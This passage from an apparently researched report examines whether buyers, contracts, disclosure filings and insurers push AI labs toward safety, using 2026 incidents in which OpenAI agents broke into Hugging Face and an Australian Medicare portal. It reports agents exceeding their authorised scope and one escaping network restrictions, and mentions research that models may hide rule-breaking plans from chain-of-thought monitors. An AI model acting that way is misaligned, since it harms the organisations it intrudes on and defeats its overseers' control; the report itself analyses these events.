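| No screening | $20 | | 10 million | $8 | $80 million |
| The lab absorbs the cost | $20 | | 10 million | $7 | $70 million |
| It raises the price and customers seldom switch | $21 | -1 | 9.5 million | $8 | $76 million |
| It raises the price and customers switch easily | $21 | -4 | 8 million | $8 | $64 million |
| Every lab adds screening and raises its price | $21 | -0.5 | 9.75 million | $8 | $78 million |

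If customers seldom switch, the lab can pass on the cost of the screening and lose only $4 million a month. If they switch easily, raising the price would lose it $16 million, so it would do better to absorb the cost and lose $10 million. It would do better still to skip the screening, unless the screening attracted more than about 1.4 million extra subscribers. That seems unlikely, since the screening mostly protects people who don't subscribe, and subscribers can't see whether it works.

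The loss is smallest when every lab does the same, because customers then have no cheaper rival to switch to and can only pay the extra dollar or do without. This is why the elasticity in that row is lower. Competition law would generally stop the labs from agreeing on the higher price, but a government or a large enough group of buyers could require all of them to do the screening.

If only one lab raised its prices, firms that route requests by price would cut their use of its models more sharply than consumers would. When two models pass the same quality check and one costs 5% more, the router may send no requests to the more expensive one. A buyer can prevent this by also requiring models to meet a safety standard, which excludes the cheaper model if it falls short.

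Safety work is easier to pay for when its cost does not grow with usage, at least for a large lab. A $20 million-a-year testing programme costs about 17 cents a month per subscriber for a lab with 10 million subscribers, but $1.67 for a lab with 1 million. Delaying a release may cost even more, because people switch most when new models come out. A lab that holds a model back for three months of testing misses a surge in sign-ups and may lose subscribers to whichever rival releases first.

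Egan and colleagues found that consumers care enough about quality to give a lab with a clearly better model some power over its prices. The lab could charge more to pay for testing and screening, but its customers would have more trouble making it spend the money that way, because they would lose more by leaving. So far the leading labs' models have been converging, which makes it easier for customers to leave and harder for labs to charge extra for safety.

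## Whether business customers left OpenAI after its agents broke into other companies

In the summer of 2026, business customers had an unusually good reason to switch providers. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its pre-release models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during an internal test (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that for several days nobody at OpenAI knew what the models had done.

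In June another OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public two weeks later, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about its agents' activity, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

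### Looking for customers who left

One news search found no named company that had paused or cancelled OpenAI's services after the Hugging Face break-in. The search did not cover banks, hospitals and universities separately, so it could have missed a hospital that suspended a trial or a university that put out a statement. Companies also have little reason to announce that they have dropped a software supplier.

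Companies reacted in public, but mostly not as customers. Three days after OpenAI's admission, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Perrigo reported that OpenAI signed it too. The following Monday, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. The companies seem to have been thinking about what regulators might do next and how to protect themselves.

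Better defences make sense for a company worried about being attacked as Hugging Face was, because they help whichever lab's model attacks it. Cancelling an OpenAI account would not protect the company, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests and did not choose their targets based on who was a customer.

### What the monthly payment data show

The best evidence on departures comes from Ramp, a corporate card company that publishes the share of its US business customers paying each lab. The table starts with May, from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), and ends with October, from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Changes are in percentage points and don't always match the difference between two rows, apparently because Ramp revises earlier months.

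| Month (2026) | News about OpenAI | Paid OpenAI | Change | Paid Anthropic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | | 39.5% | -0.1 | 41.0% | +2.5 |
| June | | 39.5% | -0.1 | 42.4% | +1.4 |
| July | Admits the Hugging Face break-in | 39.7% | +0.23 | 43.5% | +1.1 |
| August | Announces a training pause | 39.8% | +0.09 | 43.8% | +0.34 |
| September | Medicare breach, another pause | 40.6% | +1.12 | 43.8% | +0.25 |
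| October | Apologises to Australia | 40.6% | 0 | 44.8% | +1.1 |

The share of Ramp's businesses that pay OpenAI did not fall in any month after the break-in became public. It had fallen slightly in May and June, when nobody outside knew of either incident. A large loss of customers would have been visible, since a net loss of 1% of the roughly 28,000 Ramp businesses that pay OpenAI would have lowered the share by 0.4 points.

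Anthropic's lead over OpenAI widened from 2.9 points in June to 4.2 in October, but it had been widening faster in the spring. Anthropic first passed OpenAI on this measure in April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026).

The October figures look most like a reaction. In that first full month after the Medicare news, OpenAI gained nothing, while Anthropic rose by 1.1 points and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, rose by 2.2 points to 6.3%. But probably few companies chose SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, because they wanted a more careful lab. Ramp's economist Kharazian attributed its growth to its coding tools and a popular agent. Spending on OpenAI's tokens also grew by 2.1% that month, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's.

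However, as The Decoder pointed out, the index tracks which labs a company pays but not how much it uses them. A firm that moved 90% of its work to Claude in August and kept a few paid ChatGPT accounts would still count as an OpenAI customer. Ramp also reports the net change, so new customers may offset those that left.

In August the top 1% of firms cut their monthly AI spending per employee by 9.7%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Kharazian attributed the fall partly to engineers' summer holidays and partly to cheaper models. A month later, in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, he abandoned the holiday explanation because firms had bought more tokens over the same period, and he blamed falling prices instead. The increase in tokens also counts against the break-ins as a cause, since companies that had become nervous about agents would presumably have used them less.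 Kharazian did not mention the incidents.

### Why rising revenue doesn't settle it

OpenAI's sales seemed to be growing strongly at the time. Press reports put its run rate above $40 billion in mid-August, and a later figure was about $50 billion. If the two figures were calculated on the same basis, the run rate grew by up to a quarter in the weeks after the break-in. Unnamed people gave Axios a figure of $70 billion in September, but that included partners' sales, so the $50 billion figure is probably a better comparison.

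But sales can grow even when some customers leave. If customers who made up 3% of OpenAI's token sales had left in October, the others would have needed to increase their spending by only 5.3% to produce the 2.1% growth that Ramp recorded.

Hundreds of small and medium-sized companies could have left without noticeably reducing the labs' revenue, because the labs depend on a few heavy users. In October the median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median firm overall spent $16.32. If an ordinary company with 600 staff had given up AI in protest, one extra employee at a typical heavy user would have replaced its spending. The loss of a few large customers would have been easier to see.

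Stagnant revenue doesn't show that customers left, either, since the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in a month. Answering the question would require knowing what share of June's business customers were still paying in October, and how much of their work they still gave to OpenAI. OpenAI must have these figures. Ramp could probably work them out for its own customers, but its monthly updates give only the net change.

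If few business customers left OpenAI, it was probably not because of their contracts, since businesses that had signed or seen the contracts told Kharazian that the terms were not very restrictive.

### The Australian government's two roles

The Australian government was both a victim and a customer, which gave it more ways to respond than an ordinary business, but it was a very small customer. OpenAI's first federal contract was a one-year, $50,000 software deal with the Treasury in June 2025, and it won a second that October without competing bids, according to Startup Daily's *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract* (2025). OpenAI earns $50,000 in about half a minute. Unless renewed, the Treasury deal would have run out in June 2026, the month of the breach. Four searches found no report that Canberra paused or cancelled an OpenAI contract afterwards.

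The Australian government instead set up a taskforce, whose work will include considering whether OpenAI committed a criminal offence, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It also joined more than 20 countries in backing a call for control of the most advanced models, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reported. The breach strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

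On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Australia to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry. He said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches. No customer is known to have won concessions as large from OpenAI over the incidents. Australia won them through the threat of legislation and extensive bad publicity.

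The government had reasons to go no further. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", and the portal was an old system whose data ministers wanted to move anyway, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government also wanted investment from American AI companies. In early September, when OpenAI's security team had already known about the Medicare breach for weeks, Marles had met Altman in California to discuss working together on new models.

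Emails and text messages tabled in parliament on 23 November show that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. It wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the email about a day and a half later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* also quotes a message from the agency's head of cybersecurity, who planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement".

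Victims understandably want confidentiality, because announcing a weakness before fixing it invites other attackers. Altman said that when OpenAI's agents had found vulnerabilities in other companies, those companies would decide whether to disclose them. OpenAI's other customers therefore can't find out who most of the 100 or more notified organisations are, or how serious each case was. A buyer deciding whether to leave had to judge from the few incidents that became public.

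### Whether buyers had a cleaner alternative

Most of the obvious alternatives to OpenAI had similar problems. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents in the weeks after OpenAI's admission, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI замедлила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после неожиданного взлома*, which relayed the BBC. Google's Gemini had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026). Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no break-ins by its agents into the country's government systems, but this gives little reassurance to businesses elsewhere.

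A buyer who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google over the break-ins would therefore only have joined the swap of customers that Hirschman described.

It is also hard to judge which lab's agents are safest from how many incidents each lab reports. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A lab that reports nothing may have safer agents, or it may not have looked. If customers left the lab that disclosed the most incidents, they would be penalizing it for looking as well as for the incidents, which would give every lab a reason to look less.

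A company could instead use an open-weights model on its own servers, or rent one through a platform that hosts many models. In June, 5.8% of firms that bought AI used such platforms, up from 4.5% in January. The share reached 6.4% by August, growing by about 0.3 points a month after the break-in, close to the earlier pace. In June, 85.8% of the firms using these platforms also paid OpenAI, so most had not left it, according to Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Open models also worry some safety advocates more than OpenAI's do. Perrigo noted that users can sometimes remove their guardrails, and that the best ones are widely thought to be three to six months behind the models that attacked Hugging Face.

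Buyers had another reason to stay, since the incidents were only weak evidence about the products they were paying for. The Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A careful buyer might still conclude that a lab that can't contain its own tests could also misjudge what its released agents will do on a customer's network. That seems to me a fair inference about the whole industry, but it gives no reason to prefer one of these labs to another.

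### What led OpenAI to pause

OpenAI slowed its work several times after the break-in. On 7 August it paused any activity on Astra, its next generation of models, that did not yet meet tighter security controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in testing and training, with its largest planned training run still on hold, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. On 25 September it halted training of its newest models again. Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

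OpenAI's own findings are the best-supported explanation for all of these. The company tied the August restrictions to its Preparedness Framework, the plan it had already published for models with potentially critical abilities. Reuters reported that the break-in surprised OpenAI's officials, and that the company had been running several tests at once, which produced more data than employees could keep up with. According to OpenAI, the September pause followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions.

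Lawmakers and regulators probably come next. Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents* described growing pressure from lawmakers and technology experts to slow down. OpenAI made its September announcement a day after Albanese raised the Medicare breach at the United Nations, though it may have decided earlier that week. President Trump was pushing the other way, saying the country would not be "putting on brakes".

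There is less evidence of staff pressure than there was over the Pentagon contract, when employees openly criticised OpenAI. Neither Reuters nor Mint mentions employees demanding a pause. They may have done so privately, and those struggling to keep up with the test data had good reason to.

Neither account mentions customers as a reason for the pause, and the payment data show no loss of business large enough to have forced it. A pause also has a drawback for customers, who wait longer for the next model.

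Customers could still have influenced OpenAI even if none left. A business that gives an agent access to its files and accounts expects it to follow instructions, so an agent that exceeds its authority would be a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it feared how business customers would react when the model went wrong. But outsiders cannot distinguish that fear from ordinary caution, since both would lead to the same decision.

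The pauses may also have been meant to show that OpenAI took safety seriously. Gina Neff, who runs the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, thought the company was in effect trying to prove this with a public statement, according to 24tv.ua. Customers could not verify much of what OpenAI said. One of its main remedies was chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. OpenAI officials acknowledged open questions about how effective this is, and some early research suggests that a model may not write down its plans to break a rule.

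### What companies tell investors about AI risks

Customers who want to know a supplier's risks before something goes wrong could check its financial filings, because US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that matter to investors and makes them liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. It sorted both into 24 types of risk and checked whether each company had disclosed the type of risk that later caused harm.

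For 1,901 incidents, the companies had filings from both before and after.

| Whether the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, where the AI made errors, broke down or came under attack. They did so for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as damage to the supply of reliable news or to democratic processes. Allmendinger and colleagues' explanation is that a failing product costs its maker money, whereas a harm spread across a whole society has no single victim to hold the company to account. This is another example of the free-riding problem.

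Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In 2026 OpenAI did announce the Hugging Face break-in, but Australians learned of the Medicare incident from their prime minister. The study doesn't show how OpenAI or Anthropic compares with other companies, because OpenAI is private and Anthropic listed its shares only after the last filings in the study.

Two language models did most of the sorting, and a human coder agreed closely with the main one on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. The headline figure depends more on how finely the researchers divided the risks. The share of incidents whose risk the company never disclosed is 50% with 24 categories, 42% with seven broad ones, and 26% if a mention of any AI harm counts as disclosure.

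Better disclosure might change what companies do. The paper cites research finding that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

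## What business buyers ask for in AI contracts

Besides reading an AI supplier's financial filings for risks, a business can question the supplier before buying, write conditions into the contract and later check that the supplier meets them. Business buyers have done this to protect their data and to shield themselves from copyright claims, but they have seldom asked how a lab tests its models for dangerous abilities.

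### How a bank buys an AI service

Banks are the easiest buyers to follow because their regulators publish what they look for. Three US regulators issued joint guidance on outside suppliers on 6 June 2023, according to *Third-Party Relationships* (2023) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, a bank is as responsible for work it gives to a supplier as for work it does itself, so it has its own reason to check the supplier.

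A bank that wanted a language model to draft replies to customers' complaints would start by estimating the damage if the service failed or leaked data. If the damage could be serious, the bank's directors might review the plan themselves.

The bank would then send the lab a security questionnaire. The regulators suggest it cover the supplier's finances, security tests, subcontractors, insurance and handling of incidents. The lab can answer much of this with existing documents, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant assesses its security controls. In its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security standards, also tells customers to request evidence of "model safety measures". That phrase could cover tests of whether a model will help with weapons, but a buyer could also accept a description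 of the model's content filters.

If the lab won't answer, the regulators advise the bank to record what information is missing and then look for other evidence, add its own controls or choose another supplier.

Legal review comes next and mostly concerns who pays when something goes wrong. The law firm Bristows' *Buying AI five questions that should shape the contract* warns that a supplier's promise to cover claims over a model's output can look broad but be limited by a cap or exception in another document. Lawyers therefore have to read the usage policy, the data terms and the main agreement together.

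For the contract itself, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) lists ten subjects that every service agreement must cover:

- the scope and location of the service
- information security
- how the supplier manages changes
- logging and monitoring
- incidents
- the right to audit
- termination
- moving to another system
- privacy
- keeping the service running

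Banks may also want the terms that bank regulators suggest, which include a right to end the contract without penalty if the bank's main regulator orders it to, and liability limits proportional to what the bank could lose.

AI agents need tighter contract terms because they take actions as well as write text. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) recommends that contracts state what an agent may do and when it must stop and ask a person. For example, a customer service agent might be allowed to answer questions about an account but not to waive a fee.

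After signing, the bank has to keep checking the product, because the supplier can change the underlying model. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends reviewing supplier agreements at least once a year and asks auditors to look for a way to return to an earlier version. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their examiners also check. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the agencies' umbrella group published the questions and documents examiners may use in September 2026. Even a bank that says it uses no AI may have to produce its list of vendors and records of recent platform changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, since a supplier may have added AI in a routine update.

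### How much of this is compulsory

US regulators have mostly avoided hard rules for AI. When they revised their guidance on banks' statistical models in April 2026, they left out generative AI and AI agents because they considered them too new. They also said banks would not face supervisory criticism for ignoring the guidance, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks' general duty to manage risk still applies to generative AI and agents, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out.

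On 4 November the OCC published a framework for examiners on what it calls "super intelligence", meaning generative and agentic AI. The framework covers notice of AI incidents, changes to a supplier's model and responsibility for the model's errors, but imposes no new requirements, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Mayer Brown noted that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. The 2023 guidance on suppliers may change, since the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists proposed new guidance dated 11 September.

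Nonbinding guidance can still influence a bank when an examiner asks questions. By October the three federal regulators were asking banks how they limit AI agents, track their decisions and shut them down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times that relied on unnamed sources.

The European Union has gone further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for financial firms since January 2025. The act requires these firms' contracts for critical technology services to include rights of access, inspection and audit. A lab that wants to sell such services to a bank can't simply refuse these terms, and the bank doesn't have to use any bargaining power to get them.

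Outside banking, many companies ask for much less. Bloomberg Law searched more than 670 technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that AI-specific terms were rare (*AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar*, 2026). These were publicly filed contracts, and US companies generally file only those that matter to investors, so the search would have missed most ordinary AI subscriptions. The British trade body techUK reached a similar view after a workshop. Its white paper, relayed by Wired-Gov, describes buyers relying on contract and tort law for risks that neither was designed to handle.

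### What buyers won in 2023

Business buyers' clearest win was on training data. In February 2023 JPMorgan restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT, and several other large banks did the same. Samsung banned such tools that spring after engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT. On 1 March OpenAI announced that it would stop training on data sent through its API unless the customer opted in, describing the change as a response to developers' feedback. Altman told CNBC in May that "customers clearly want us not to train on their data", a plainer acknowledgement of customers' influence than labs usually give.

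Buyers' next concern was copyright. Artists, authors and programmers were suing AI companies, and business customers worried that they would be sued too. Within four months the largest suppliers had all promised to defend their customers.

| Date | Company | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | OpenAI | No training on API data without consent |
| 28 August 2023 | OpenAI | No training on chats in the new ChatGPT Enterprise |
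| 7 September 2023 | Microsoft | To defend business users of its Copilot products against copyright claims |
| 12 October 2023 | Google | To cover claims over both training data and output |
| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI | To defend ChatGPT Enterprise customers and API developers |
| December 2023 | Anthropic | To defend commercial customers from January 2024 |

These promises protected the buyers themselves and cost the labs little compared with losing corporate customers. Rivals had to match them quickly or lose sales.

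The promise not to train covers only the company's account, so an employee who uses a personal account at work falls under the consumer terms. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers, but not business customers, to let it train on their chats, with the permission switched on by default. The promise also doesn't stop a lab from storing data. In 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve data it would normally have deleted, including data from many API customers.

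The indemnities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms in force in 2025 also excluded claims that arose because the customer had changed the output, supplied infringing material or should have known that the use was unlawful. They excluded most trademark claims over output used in trade as well. OpenAI's did not cover customers who had switched off or ignored its filters and safety features. That exclusion gives customers a financial reason to leave safeguards on, though OpenAI presumably wrote it to reduce its own legal bills.

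### What the contracts promise about safety

The standard business terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud published in 2025 were similar. The table compares them with the labs' safety frameworks, which describe how each lab tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

| Subject | Standard business terms | What the labs publish separately |
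|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | No promise to test | Frameworks describing tests for help with weapons and hacking |
| Safeguards on powerful models | No minimum level | Safeguards tied to the abilities that tests reveal |
| Incidents | Notice of a breach affecting the customer's own data | Public accounts of some incidents |
| Audits | Reports on security, and limited audits of how the lab handles personal data | Test results in model cards, some of them from outside testers |
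| Liability | Usually capped at about a year's fees, apart from the indemnities | None |

Under these terms, a customer of OpenAI had no right to be told about the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents had not touched the customer's data. The audit rights are just as narrow, since an auditor could check whether the lab had deleted a bank's files but not whether its newest model could break into the bank's computer systems.

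The liability cap matters most for agents. Suppose a hypothetical firm pays a lab $300,000 a year and loses $6 million when an agent deletes its records. If the cap is one year's fees, the firm would recover at most 5% of the loss. Anthropic warned investors that such limits may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over its agents' actions, according to Financial Express' *AI cyber risks ‘went up 10-fold’ after Anthropic’s Mythos, JPMorgan CEO says*.

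Customers usually can't enforce the safety frameworks that AI labs publish. Business contracts normally state that they are the whole agreement, which makes it hard to rely on a promise published elsewhere. A lab can also change its framework without its customers' agreement. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach.

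A buyer could close part of this gap by attaching the framework to the contract. Lawyers already do something similar with ordinary terms. The US law firm Loeb (2026) described attaching the terms in force on the signing date, or barring changes that make the customer materially worse off. A lab would probably not agree to pay damages whenever it changed its testing policy. It might agree to warn the customer of a change and let the customer leave a multi-year deal early, which would cost the lab nothing as long as it kept to the framework.

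Most buyers would struggle to get even that. Lewis Silkin, a British law firm, says "Large LLM providers rarely negotiate". Loeb found suppliers increasingly cautious about taking on risk, so a buyer's success often depended more on the size and timing of the deal than on the buyer's arguments.

### What buyers say matters to them

Surveys seldom separate safety from security. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at US companies with at least 50 employees for *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. As reasons for switching models, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% extra capabilities.

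This doesn't show that safety came first. With 600 respondents the margin of error is about four points, and it would be wider if only those who had switched answered. Respondents could give several reasons, and those worried about leaking client files would have chosen the same answer as those worried about engineered viruses. Small changes in the question also matter a great deal. In the same survey, only 1% named price as a concern when choosing AI applications.

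Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and reported that security and cost had become closer in importance to accuracy and reliability. Neither this survey nor Menlo's measured what buyers would give up for better testing. Both firms also had a stake in the results, since Menlo had invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI. A more useful survey would offer buyers two equally good models, one costing 5% more but with published results from outside testers, and ask which they would buy.

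### Why one buyer rarely asks about catastrophes

Free riding explains much of this, but contracts also suit some harms better than others. A contract compensates the people who sign it. If a model helped somebody release a pathogen, most victims would have no contract with the lab, and refunding one customer's annual fees would not help them. People without a contract have to rely on regulators or the courts. A nonprofit AI safety group has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, according to Financial Express.

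The people who handle these purchases also have narrower responsibilities than public safety. A bank's lawyers answer for its losses, its security staff for its systems, and its examiners for its financial soundness. A purchasing officer who delayed a useful product for three months over bioweapons testing would have to explain the delay to colleagues and would get no credit for any disaster this prevented.

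Buyers also have limited bargaining power. A customer who can win only two changes to a standard contract will probably choose a lower price and a higher liability cap rather than safety terms.

Hacking is the main exception, because banks fear being the victims. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said in October that AI risks "went up 10-fold after Mythos", an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. A bank has reason to care how every lab limits such a model, but its contracts bind only its own suppliers.

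### Buying standards and outside auditors

Buyers could work together. The 2023 guidance notes that banks may gain an advantage by negotiating as a group, and it lets them pool their checks on a supplier. A fairly small group might have enough influence, because spending is concentrated. About 250 customers each spent at least $10 million with Anthropic over twelve months, which implies a total of roughly $2.5 billion or more.

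Payment cards offer a partial precedent. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and other card companies combined their security rules into one standard that shops must follow to accept their cards. It worked because shops could hardly refuse cards and because fraud cost the card industry money. AI buyers have less power over their suppliers, and a standard on catastrophic risk would mostly protect people other than the buyers. Competition law also limits what buyers can do together, since a joint refusal to buy is legally riskier than a shared questionnaire.

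Large companies have begun to organise, although not yet around contracts. *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026), citing two unnamed people, reports that by August 2026 Dimon was trying to unite companies around shared AI safeguards. The Consumer Bankers Association had already brought banks together with cloud and generative AI providers to discuss the rules on supplier risk (*Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable*, 2026). In November, JPMorgan, General Motors and Pfizer were among the companies seeking a bigger say in AI policy, according to *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026). Lobbying may suit them better than bargaining, because a law would bind every lab without each company having to negotiate.

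Buyers can also ask for certification to ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, published in December 2023. An organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider effects on individuals and society, and review its performance. An outside body audits the organisation and, if it meets the standard, issues a certificate, usually for three years with yearly checks. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

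Certification makes a buyer's work easier. A consultant whose firm sells advice on the subject described it in Computer Weekly's *Security pros should prepare for tough questions on AI in 2026* (2025) as a signal to clients, regulators and insurers. The standard covers management, so a lab could pass without an auditor testing its models. It also sets no level of danger at which a lab must stop. AIUC-1, a newer standard linked to insurance, does involve testing AI agents.

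Audits of the labs' safety work would come closer to what a worried buyer needs. California's and Illinois's 2026 laws provide for independent auditors. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary White House accord and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

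One audit could serve thousands of customers, which would remove much of the cost that deters a single buyer. Checking that a lab followed its own framework is easier than judging whether the framework is good enough, but a lab with a weak framework could pass such a check. The lab would normally choose and pay the auditor, as companies do with their accountants, so the auditor might hesitate to report problems for fear of losing a client. Buyers would also need to see the findings. A bank's contract could require a copy of each report and let the bank leave if the lab doesn't fix a serious problem by a stated date. Examiners already expect banks to read their suppliers' security audits, and could expect them to read these too.

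## Insurers that exclude AI losses or set conditions for covering them

Few business buyers can judge how well an AI supplier tests its products. An insurer could do this for thousands of firms at once, and would have a financial reason to, because it pays when a product causes a loss. So far, many large US insurers have instead sought permission to stop covering AI losses. A few specialists do cover them, sometimes on condition that somebody tests the AI regularly. Those conditions affect the companies that build and run AI agents, but have little effect on the labs whose models the agents use.

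### How an insurer could pass on a safety demand

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how often a loss will happen and how much it will cost, then adding its expenses, its profit and a margin for unusually bad years. As an invented example, suppose a firm's AI customer service agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim. The expected loss is $20,000, and the insurer charges $30,000. If a better filter would halve the chance of a claim, the insurer can halve the premium, saving the firm $15,000 a year. If only the AI supplier can provide the filter, the firm has a reason to ask for it and knows what it is worth.

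Insurance can also ease the free-riding problem. Where the law makes firms pay for harm to outsiders, a firm with liability insurance pays premiums now for the risk of being sued later.

Insurers have worked to reduce risks in other fields. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address the fire hazards of electrical equipment. Later, US malpractice insurers pooled their claims so that anaesthetists could learn what was harming patients. Anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices paid 15% to 25% less for malpractice insurance, and anaesthesia deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better drugs and equipment probably explain some of that fall.

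An anaesthetist can change their own practice, but a firm that uses an AI agent often depends on the lab that made the model to fix it. Labs cap their liability at about a year's fees and seldom negotiate. Even large companies accept terms from labs that they would refuse from any other kind of supplier, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

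### The exclusions of 2026

A commercial general liability policy pays when a business injures somebody, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as libel. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard wording most US insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

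- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, the category that includes libel.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy, and its definitions help determine which losses it removes. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as any machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". That seems to include an email program that suggests replies.

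The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS, which cites a November 2025 Financial Times report for the wording, objects that a plaintiff could strip a company of its cover just by alleging that AI was involved.

The most repeated figure about these exclusions, that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests, comes from a report in The Information on 23 April 2026. It counts requests, so it doesn't show how many states approved any of them. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026), an opinion piece by the marketing chief of a security company, claims that insurers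 won approval in all 50 states but gives no source.

PYMNTS also relayed an estimate that ISO's forms underlie about 82% of US property and casualty policies, so the AI exclusions could spread widely. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to use AI exclusions, but filing only gives them the option. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims over generative AI were likely to increase, but it has no current plans to use its exclusion, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The broker Gallagher had begun to see AI exclusions in policies, according to Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*.

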